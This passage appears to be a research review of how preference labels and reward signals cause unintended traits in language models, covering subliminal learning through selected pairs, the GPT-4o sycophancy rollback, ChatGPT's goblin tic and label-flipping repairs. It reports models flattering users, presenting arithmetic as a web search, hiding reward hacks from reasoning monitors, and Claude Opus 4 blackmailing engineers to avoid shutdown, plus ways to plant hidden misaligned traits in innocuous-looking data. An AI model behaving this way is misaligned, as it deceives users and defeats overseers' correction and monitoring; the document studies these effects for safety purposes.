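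Other results from the same study are harder to reconcile with the account. If the selected character were all that mattered, SFT and GRPO for the same trait should have similar side effects, but their spillover profiles had a correlation of only 0.42. In an earlier version of the experiment, SFT for traits that seem opposed, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, did not shift a model's internal activations in opposite directions. The uneven results of Black and colleagues also suggest that a model can learn to cheat without adopting a villain's other habits.

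A defender of the account could answer that example answers reflect other traits of their author besides the intended one, so SFT and GRPO may select different characters. There is some evidence for this. When the researchers trained a Llama model on ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B, its traits moved towards Qwen's, and the shift in each trait had a correlation of 0.90 with the original difference between the two models. With answers from a Nemotron model, the correlation was only 0.38, no better than chance.

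This defence makes the account harder to test, because almost any pattern of spillover would fit some character. Cooperation training might select a considerate colleague or someone who goes along with anything, and the account alone gives no way to predict which. "Helpful" is just as ambiguous in instructions to labellers. Claude's forecasts based on the persona account were no better than its forecasts without a theory. A fairer test would be to prompt a model to play each of several characters, measure which one makes the training answers most likely, and record that character's other traits as a prediction before training.

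## Experiments with preference pairs that look unrelated to the effect

In the spillover experiments, the training answers displayed some trait, such as cooperation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pick up a trait from data that looks unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Anthropic reported that the effect did not reliably cross between different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained patterns specific to one model.

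In that experiment, the student imitated text that a biased model had written. A preference label seems able to carry much less hidden signal, because it adds no text. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether labels can still change a behaviour that appears nowhere in the data.

### Log-probabilities as inner products

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) traces such effects to a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. The researchers describe a behaviour by a system prompt s, a standing instruction such as "You really love owls". Their hypothesis is that the log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x is approximately an inner product:

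log P(y | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, y)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers representing the behaviour, and ψ(x, y) is a list of the same length representing the data. The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Lists of about 10,000 numbers give a good approximation, even though far more prompts and answers are possible.

Syla and Li (2026) summarise the earlier evidence in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The evidence comes from tables of log-probabilities with a row for each opening text and a column for each continuation. A short list of numbers for each row and column reproduces most of the table, and the error shrinks as the lists get longer. Models acquire this structure during pretraining. However, according to the reading-group slides *Subliminal Effects* (Stanford, 2026), a transformer could in principle violate the hypothesis, and the test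 they describe used Wikipedia passages rather than system prompts.

If the hypothesis holds, adding the system prompt moves the model in the direction v = φ(s) − φ(no system prompt). A preference pair also has a direction, ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B), where A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one. Training on the pair pushes the model a little way in that direction. Aden-Ali and colleagues score each pair by how well the two directions agree:

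w = log [P(A | x, s) / P(B | x, s)] − log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] ≈ v · (ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B))

Computing w requires only the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to both answers with and without the system prompt, not the vectors. Suppose the chosen answer to a question about tax returns is 3 times as likely as the rejected one without the system prompt, and 3.3 times as likely with the instruction to love owls in the system prompt. Then w is ln(3.3/3), or about 0.095, even though neither answer mentions an owl. The method, called logit-linear selection, adjusts these scores for answer length and keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

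### Adding up tiny correlations

A simplified example shows why weak scores can matter. Suppose each pair's direction is a random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. Its component along v is typically about 0.01 in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. In the tenth of pairs with the highest scores, the average component is only 0.0175, so each vector is about 89 degrees away from v. But when 25,000 of these high-scoring vectors are added, their components along v add up, while their components in other directions mostly cancel.

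| Pairs in the training data | Average component along v | Total along v | Total in other directions | Angle between the total and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 picked at random | 0 | within a few units of 0 | 158 | about 90° |
| 25,000 from the top tenth | 0.0175 | 438 | 158 | 20° |
| 25,000 unselected, with a slight shared lean | 0.001 | 25 | 158 | 81° |
| 250,000 unselected, with the same lean | 0.001 | 250 | 500 | 63° |

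The last two rows apply to ordinary preference data. A lean of 0.001 is a tenth of the typical component of a single pair, so nobody could detect it by reading examples. But its total grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The lean can build up without anyone selecting pairs if some feature of the dataset makes them all lean the same way. This example leaves out the strong directions that real pairs also share, such as a preference for longer answers.

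Aden-Ali and colleagues prove a related result for DPO. Under the inner-product hypothesis and some further assumptions, training on the selected pairs shifts a model's relative preferences between answers in a way that correlates with the shift the system prompt would have caused. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also addresses how training on one prompt can change the answers to another, which the covariance result leaves open.

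The argument depends on two assumptions: that training mostly changes the model's default position φ and leaves ψ alone, and that different models have similar ψ. Syla and Li also conclude that such data brings out tendencies a model already has instead of transmitting new information. Similarly, under the persona account, training brings out characters the model learned in pretraining.

### Animals, languages and a despot

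Shetty, one of the researchers, describes the main experiments in the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026). The team used OLMo 2 7B as the teacher to score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. They kept the highest-scoring tenth, removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour, and trained students on the remaining pairs. They then tested the students with no system prompt.

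| System prompt used for scoring | Filter on the training pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Love an animal and bring it up in everything | No mention of the animal | Mentions of the animal in answers to 10 general-knowledge prompts |
| Always answer in a particular language | English only | Answers in that language to 10 general-knowledge prompts |
| Be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | No pairs directly related to the prompt | Answers that an AI judge considered misaligned |

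All three behaviours appeared in the trained students. For example, one model asked about budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills. The language result is the hardest to explain by relevant content that the filter missed, because keeping only English data is simple and removes nearly all such content. Tyrannical content is harder to filter out, since an answer can be domineering without containing any particular word.

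*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same selected pairs also worked on students with different architectures, which supports the assumption that different models have similar ψ. But the owl-loving teacher's numbers did not reliably affect students built on other base models, as they should have if the assumption held for every kind of text. Perhaps models represent ordinary language in similar ways but differ more in how they represent random numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites later work in which hidden traits did cross between models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

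Hu and colleagues also repeated the selection with a comparison against random pairs, which is needed to rule out drift. They used a teacher with only about 1 billion parameters to pick 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs for sycophancy and another 25,000 for misalignment. The students trained on only the first 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of each answer. The five students were the teacher and four unrelated models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

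The researchers measured sycophancy by having a user tentatively suggest an answer to a factual question, then comparing the model's accuracy after correct and incorrect suggestions. A model trained on the selected pairs showed more of the target trait than both the original model and a model trained on 25,000 random pairs. The extra increase therefore came from the choice of pairs, not from DPO training in general. Hu and colleagues list filters only for length and duplicates, so some of the selected pairs may have openly displayed flattery or malice.

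### Labels from a biased judge

In those experiments, the hidden signal lies in the choice of pairs, and the original labels are unchanged. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a biased judge can pass on its bias by labelling an unbiased model's text. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge was another copy of the same model, with a system prompt telling it to love cats, lions or pandas.

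For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much the biased prompt raised its log-probability compared with a neutral prompt. The continuation with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest the rejected answer. They trained one student on these labels and another with every label swapped. They also trained a control student on labels from an unbiased judge. Under DPO, the first two students are trained on the same text, so any difference between them must come from the labels or from chance variation between runs.

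| Target animal | Change in preference for it, original labels (points) | Swapped labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The labels clearly affected the students' preference for cats and lions, but hardly affected their preference for pandas. SFT on the chosen or rejected continuations alone produced gaps of only 1.2 to 2.3 points. Magistrali and colleagues conclude that a bias can pass through a single bit of information per pair. The judge's choices contained more than one bit, because the judge also picked which two of the five continuations to use. There are 20 ways to pick a winner and a loser from five, which is about 4.3 bits.

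They also report that a second round of training strengthened the effect with SFT, but with DPO the gap shrank for all three animals, to 8.2 points for cats, 9.6 for lions and 0.2 for pandas.

The weakest results came from the most realistic version of the judge. Developers usually ask an AI judge which of two answers is better and don't inspect its internal probabilities. When the researchers asked the judge to name the answer that better reflected its "inner preferences", there were few questions on which the student trained on the original labels liked the target animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did: 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Without transmission, these figures should be near 50%, so the labels appear to have had the opposite of the expected effect.

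A judge biased through fine-tuning did better for lions and pandas (58% to 84%) but still scored only 0% to 2% for cats. The published margins of error account for the 50 test questions but not for differences between training runs, so some of these reversals may be due to chance differences between two students. The evidence that ordinary AI verdicts transmit hidden preferences is therefore weak, even when the judge is deliberately biased and the prompt asks for its preferences.

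### Neutral conversations from four countries

Human labellers could also pass on traits without intending to. A small exploratory experiment tested this with the PRISM dataset. The researchers kept only everyday conversations, leaving out those about values or controversial subjects. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO, using about 600 pairs from each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico).

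If the labels had transmitted opinions, each model should have moved towards public opinion in its own country. The researchers compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of people in each country, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. The US and UK models matched their own country slightly better than the other three, by 0.022 and 0.021, while the Mexican and Chilean models matched theirs slightly worse, by 0.016 and 0.033. None of these differences was distinguishable from zero. All four models were closest to US and UK opinion, probably because they shared the same pretraining.

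The two models differed slightly in style. The US model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the UK model used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features, and chance alone would produce about one. A classifier correctly identified which model wrote an answer 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so even a clear difference could not be attributed to their labels alone.

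This null result doesn't rule out that labels from ordinary people can transmit opinions, because 600 pairs may be too few. In a different experiment, the preference pairs were number lists. A teacher model with an animal preference wrote the chosen answers, and an unbiased model wrote the rejected ones. DPO on about 26,000 pairs had almost no effect on the student's preference, but DPO on about 250,000 pairs passed on the teacher's preference.

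How much of a trait a model picks up also depends on the training method. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a set of small matrices added to its frozen weights. The adapter's rank limits how complex a change it can make. In SFT on number lists, low-rank adapters picked up the teacher's preference from 10,000 examples, while high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning needed far more data. But with preference pairs from logit-linear selection, higher-rank adapters picked up more of the trait.

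The researchers have no explanation for the reversal. The two comparisons used different student models and different animals. The reversal also disappeared when the researchers asked directly for a favourite animal instead of looking for mentions in stories and everyday answers. An experiment with one rank and one dataset size could therefore miss an effect that another setup would reveal.

### Recovering the hidden trait

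If reading the pairs doesn't reveal a trait, developers need another way to look for it. Hu and colleagues search for a system prompt that would have the same effect as training on the data. They start from number lists that a teacher wrote under a hidden prompt s*. For any candidate prompt s, the average training loss equals

a constant + the average of KL( P(· | x, s*) ‖ P(· | x, s) )

The KL term is zero when the candidate is the hidden prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. In theory, the data are therefore enough to identify the prompt exactly, but nobody can check every possible text, so the researchers look for an approximate answer.

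The SALVE method first learns a "soft prompt", a series of vectors used in place of a written system prompt, to lower the training loss while the model's weights stay fixed. It then prompts the model to write out its system prompt in words. The model's replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best fit the training data. On number lists, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven other search methods that do not have the model put a soft prompt into words never named it in 20 attempts each.

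For preference pairs, SALVE uses the DPO loss in the same way. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy pairs included the instruction "stop being so doubtful", and one from the misalignment pairs began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI". Some of the recovered text was irrelevant, including a digression about carbs. An AI auditor read each prompt and predicted how training would change the model's behaviour. For almost all the students, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt that usually let the auditor identify the trait. Prompts recovered from random pairs were nearly always generic, and the auditor almost never found either trait in them.

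A trait that can be recovered from training data does not always affect the student model. SALVE recovered the animal from number lists, even though training on those lists barely changed the preferences of two Llama 3 models. When Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during both training and testing, the same models acquired the preference. Data that seem harmless under one training recipe may therefore have an effect under another.

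### Evidence from unselected data

Researchers produced most of these effects on purpose. Aden-Ali et al. and Hu et al. used a score based on the target behaviour to select pairs, and Magistrali et al. gave the judge its bias. If a large dataset contains thousands of pairs that lean towards owls or tyranny, it probably also contains thousands that lean the other way, and training on the whole dataset could cancel out the two groups' effects. The generic prompts that SALVE recovered from random pairs are consistent with this. But one short prompt can describe only a dataset's most prominent effects, so SALVE may have missed weaker ones.

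OLMo 3's preference data provide the best evidence that pairs don't always have to be selected for an effect to produce it. Nobody chose those pairs for sycophancy, yet DPO on them sharply raised the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers. Blank and colleagues found no ordinary explanation in the text. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. Anyone auditing the pairs for visible agreement would have expected sycophancy to stay the same or even fall.

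They also tried to find the pairs responsible, but removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. Training on the 25,000 pairs with the highest logit-linear scores for sycophancy raised the rate by less than 3 percentage points compared with 25,000 random pairs, and made no difference under OLMo 3's own training settings. The same kind of selection did work on Tulu 2.5. Selection probably adds little on OLMo 3 because nearly all the pairs they tested from it lean slightly towards sycophancy. The effect grew with the number of random pairs, as it does in the last two rows of the arrow example, and matching the full DPO stage took at least 75,000.

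In the unjudged half of the data, the shared lean probably comes from the difference in sycophancy between the large model that wrote the chosen answers and the small model that wrote the rejected ones. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but regenerated its preference pairs with the same two models, and confirmed that the source of the answers matters. DPO on the new pairs more than doubled the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers, compared with SFT, while DPO on the original pairs, which an AI judge had labelled, slightly lowered it.

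These experiments show that unselected pairs can change a behaviour they don't visibly contain, but the strongest case did not involve judgements of helpfulness. A more direct test would be to calculate the average score w for many behaviours over a whole dataset with ordinary helpfulness labels, and check whether it predicts how training changes those behaviours beyond drift.

The half of OLMo 3's data labelled by judges is the closest existing evidence on the effect of ordinary labels. Training on it alone raised the rate of abandoned answers less than half as much as training on the full dataset did. Blank and colleagues suggest that judges favour answers from larger, more capable models, which also tend to give way to users more often. If so, many helpfulness datasets may have a weaker form of this bias, though the slight decrease in sycophancy with Tülu 3 shows that it does not always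 make a model more sycophantic.

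## Observations of deployed models

Developers of released models often start from a strange habit that users have noticed and search a long training process for its cause, whereas experimenters choose a reward and then look for its effects. Developers' investigations cover larger models and far more users than academic experiments do, but confirming a diagnosis would mean retraining the model without the suspected reward, which is expensive.

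### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the fullest account of this kind. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT sounded overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

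OpenAI was not alarmed by this until goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, this time concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. The Nerdy system prompt partly explains the difference, because it asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. But goblin mentions had also become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that personality training was increasing them.

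To test this, the investigators took answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared how each reward signal scored those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that contained neither. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

Comparing answers to the same task controls for tasks that tend to produce both goblins and high scores, but not for other differences between the answers. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the playfulness may have raised its score rather than the goblin. Rescoring each answer with "goblin" replaced by a plain word would separate the two effects, as Zhang and colleagues did for bold text and lists. The 76.2% also measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how large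 it was.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it could not directly explain mentions of goblins in other answers. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In an invented example, mentions might double from 78 to 156 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 2 without it. If the model had learned to mention goblins more often only when given the prompt, the rate without it would have stayed at 1.

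A proportional rise would be expected if training pushed the model in the same direction whatever the prompt, because adding a constant to the log-odds of a rare word multiplies its frequency by the same factor for every prompt. The inner-product hypothesis of Aden-Ali and colleagues would predict this pattern if training shifted the model's default position and left the prompt's contribution unchanged.

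However, another reward signal, or goblins in other training data, could also have raised both rates together. A run without the Nerdy reward would show whether that reward was the cause, but OpenAI does not report one. OpenAI is suitably cautious in saying that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from Nerdy training. There is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured creature answers, and good but incomplete evidence that it caused the goblins elsewhere.

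The target property here was a playful style rather than overall helpfulness, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the scores came from a reward model trained on preference labels, a rubric or something else. The case is therefore direct evidence about rewards in general, but only indirect evidence about general-purpose preference data.

### Model outputs as training data

OpenAI proposes that the habit also spread through reused text. Developers often use answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as SFT data. If the reward has made a tic more common, SFT on these answers makes the model more likely to produce it, and the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a higher rate.

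Such a loop can turn a small effect into a large one, even if the reward gets no stronger. Suppose reinforcement learning triples the rate of a tic that begins at 1 in 10,000 answers. If every new model starts from the original rate, each one ends at 3 in 10,000. If each model instead learns the previous model's rate from reused answers, the rate rises to 3 in 10,000 after one generation, 9 after two and 27 after three.

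Reused answers can also spread a tic through preference pairs. If both answers in a pair mention goblins equally, only SFT on the chosen answer would teach the tic. But if a newer model with the tic writes most of the chosen answers and an older model writes the rejected ones, the comparison also favours the tic. OLMo 3's preference pairs appear to have spread sycophancy in much the same way.

The direct evidence for reuse at OpenAI is a search of GPT-5.5's SFT data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This shows that the habit could have passed into the new model through its SFT data, but not how much of it did.

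GPT-5.5 was never released with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This shows that the behaviour no longer depended on the personality's prompt. The increase can't be attributed to data reuse alone, because GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause of the behaviour, and OpenAI does not say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward.

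The repairs don't isolate the reward signal's effect either. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Nerdy responses had contained two thirds of those mentions, so removing the prompt would have caused a large drop whatever had happened in training. OpenAI then removed the faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, so an improvement in later models could come from either change. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless clearly relevant.

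### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update did more harm than the goblins, and its cause is less certain. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

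OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail about the training but a more tentative account of the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

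That explanation involves the balance between rewards, and a change of balance can reverse a side effect even when every reward stays the same. Suppose the primary reward takes away 0.3 points for flattery and the thumbs reward adds 0.5. With weights of 80% and 20%, flattery costs 0.14 points overall. With equal weights, it earns 0.10. For the ideal policy at β = 0.1, the first mixture cuts the odds of a flattering answer to about a quarter of their starting value, and the second nearly triples them. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

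Rolling back the update removed the sycophancy, which is good evidence that something in the update caused it. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it does not show that the thumbs signal was the cause. Laboratory experiments show that training on user feedback can produce manipulative flattery, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment" and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also suspects that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train versions of the update that each leave out one change.

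OpenAI had tested the model before release, and most of the results looked good. Its automated evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new model seemed to like it.

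The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. The update had added thumbs ratings to the reward, and the test also relied on thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that learned to win approval through flattery would therefore do well on it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and a few worried about its tone, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

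### Arithmetic in a web browser

Most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release was what OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model opened its web browser to do arithmetic and then presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI attributes the habit to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, in a passage quoted by Jayjader, a commenter on an online forum.

The diagnosis is plausible because the behaviour closely resembles what the bug rewarded. The reward didn't require deception, though, so the pretence of having searched was a side effect. Removing the bug from a new model's training may not stop the behaviour if that training reuses old answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, still found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. That rate alone can't show whether a reward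 was still encouraging the habit or GPT-5.4 had inherited it from old answers.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found calculator hacking by taking real conversations with an earlier model, deleting its last response, and having a new model write a replacement. A common weakness of observations after release is that users may change what they ask when a new model comes out, so a rise in some behaviour can come from the prompts and not the model. Reusing the earlier conversations avoids this problem, so any difference comes from the model or from imperfections in the simulation.

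Those imperfections can be large. The simulation predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the actual rate, probably because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. The method also compares whole models, so it can show that GPT-5.1 behaves worse than GPT-5 on the same prompts, but finding the reward responsible takes a separate investigation.

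### Accidental rewards for written reasoning

Google has described an accident involving a penalty rather than a preference label. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers read these thoughts to catch misbehaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

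During this training run, the penalty mostly taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, while words about hacking became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%.

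This diagnosis is better supported than those for the goblins and GPT-4o, because Google had a comparison. In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, discussion of hacking was about as frequent at the end as at the beginning. But this was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so it is closer to a laboratory experiment than an observation of a deployed model.

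OpenAI built an automated system to search its training runs for rewards accidentally computed with access to a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the system found such rewards in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster released models. OpenAI found no clear sign that this had made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

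An outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It adds that three Anthropic models (Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) had their reasoning exposed in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once.

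### A problem that began before the reward

Developers sometimes suspect that a reward caused a behaviour and then find a better explanation. In tests using fictional dilemmas, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* hypothesises that either later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the pretrained model already tended towards it and later training had failed to remove the tendency.

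Anthropic ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a smaller model and measured misbehaviour during training. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the rewards had encouraged blackmail and similar acts. Anthropic concluded that the misbehaviour came largely from the pretrained model. Nearly all of its alignment data at the time was ordinary chat without the tools that an agent uses, so the training had little effect on how the model behaved as an agent. The experiment focused on alignment training, so it is weaker evidence about other rewards, such as those for coding.

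In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for what it calls biased reasoning. The problem had become less common across its production models, and Anthropic suspects that updated training environments helped.

### Side effects that nobody reports

Observations of deployed models can reveal problems that most laboratory studies are not designed to find, because a typical experiment trains one model once, on one reward. GPT-4o became sycophantic when OpenAI combined changes that had each looked good alone, and OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more often over several generations.

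The evidence behind these diagnoses is mostly private. Outsiders can study released models to some extent, but they can't inspect OpenAI's reward signals, repeat its goblin audit or look for other words that the Nerdy reward favoured. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested whether the public WildChat dataset could replace private conversations. Estimates from WildChat of how often models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in behaviour, but public conversations don't show which reward caused it.

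The published cases are also a biased sample, because they favour habits that are easy to notice. Goblin metaphors stand out, and a simple word search can count them. If a reward made a model slightly less likely to mention a drug's side effects, there would be no unusual word to search for, and users would rarely know that anything was missing. Even a large audit can miss an obvious habit if it was designed to detect something else. OpenAI's audit of about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 was designed to detect misaligned behaviour, and the only new form it found was calculator hacking, although goblin metaphors were spreading through ChatGPT in the same months.

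These cases therefore can't show how often rewards cause side effects in deployed models. Investigators would get a fairer estimate if they started from the rewards instead of the complaints, as OpenAI did when it searched for cases where a model's reasoning had been graded and then tested for damage. Developers could use the goblin audit in the same way before a release. They could check which words and habits each reward signal favours among answers to the same task, then measure whether those habits have become more common, including in conversations where that reward never applied.

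## Experiments that try to remove a side effect

The most direct way to test what causes a side effect is to retrain the model without the suspected cause. If changing certain labels or one reward term shrinks the side effect, and an equally large change elsewhere doesn't, those labels or that term helped to cause it. Adding something that counteracts the side effect gives weaker evidence about its cause. Honesty training, for example, might reduce sycophancy whatever caused it. Many of these experiments also test only the reward model, so they don't show how the language model's behaviour would change.

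### Flipping and removing labels

After finding that Chatbot Arena voters disliked refusals, Movva and colleagues tested whether those votes make a reward model unsafe. They took the pairs in which one answer most clearly refused and the other complied, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. They evaluated it on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must score the best of four answers highest, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

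Accuracy on the safety questions was 8.9% with the original labels and 46.2% after 1,000 label flips. Because 8.9% is far below chance, the original labels must have trained the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction-following, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The gain from flipping the labels probably overstates how much harm the original labels did. If each of the 1,000 pairs pushes the reward model one unit away from refusing, removing them changes the total push from −1,000 to 0, while flipping them changes it to +1,000. Some of the gain therefore comes from the new labels in favour of refusing. Some of the refused requests were for dark fiction, so the most likely new side effect is a reward model that favours refusing harmless stories, which the reported scores don't measure separately.

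Movva and colleagues did not train a policy with the corrected reward model. They cite earlier work in which training on Arena data made policies less safe, but that work did not test the flips. The repair is also narrow, since when Movva and colleagues dropped every pair with an explicit refusal (8.8% of the data) from their analysis, they found that voters still preferred sexual content just as strongly.

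Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, compared targeted edits with random ones. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the reward models' internal activations. From its 16,384 features they kept 32 that differed strongly between chosen and rejected answers and that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. Each pair's score is

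Φ(chosen) / length of chosen − Φ(rejected) / length of rejected

where Φ adds up the activations of features linked to safe answers and subtracts those linked to unsafe ones. The researchers flipped the highest-scoring pairs to do damage, or removed the lowest-scoring pairs to make a repair, and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter version on the original RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%.

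| Change to the training pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Flip 0.5%, picked by SAFER | 86.9% | 90.8% |
| Flip 5%, picked by SAFER | 75.1% | 90.5% |
| Flip 5%, picked by the reward model's own scores | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Flip 5%, picked at random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Remove 4%, picked by SAFER | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Remove 4%, picked at random | 94.3% | 92.7% |

Flipping the labels on about 500 well-chosen preference pairs lowered the reward model's safety score by 8 points, while flipping ten times as many random pairs lowered it by 1 point. This is good evidence that those particular labels shaped the safety score. Choosing which pairs to flip by the reward model's own scores also reduced safety, but as a side effect, accuracy on chat fell almost to chance.

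Removal helped much less, partly because safety scores were already high. It raised safety by 1.6 points in this model, eliminating about a third of the remaining errors, and by 1.9 points in the 1-billion-parameter version. But the smaller model's safety scores spanned 1.8 points across runs that removed different numbers of random pairs, so some of its gain may be noise.

These datasets targeted safety, so the experiment doesn't measure a side effect. The method also suits problems caused by a small group of labels. In OLMo 3's data, nearly all the pairs seem to lean slightly towards sycophancy. Removing suspect pairs had little effect there, but reversing every label in the unjudged half made a large difference. When removal fails, the labels may therefore still be the cause, with many pairs each contributing a little.

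### New pairs that break a correlation

Relabelling can't help if a misleading feature and real quality always occur together in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing specific features of answers to create the missing combinations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tried this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

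They first measured the biases of four public reward models trained on the same preference data. For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Both versions were rewrites, so traces of rewriting could not easily explain a preference for either one. Three people then judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

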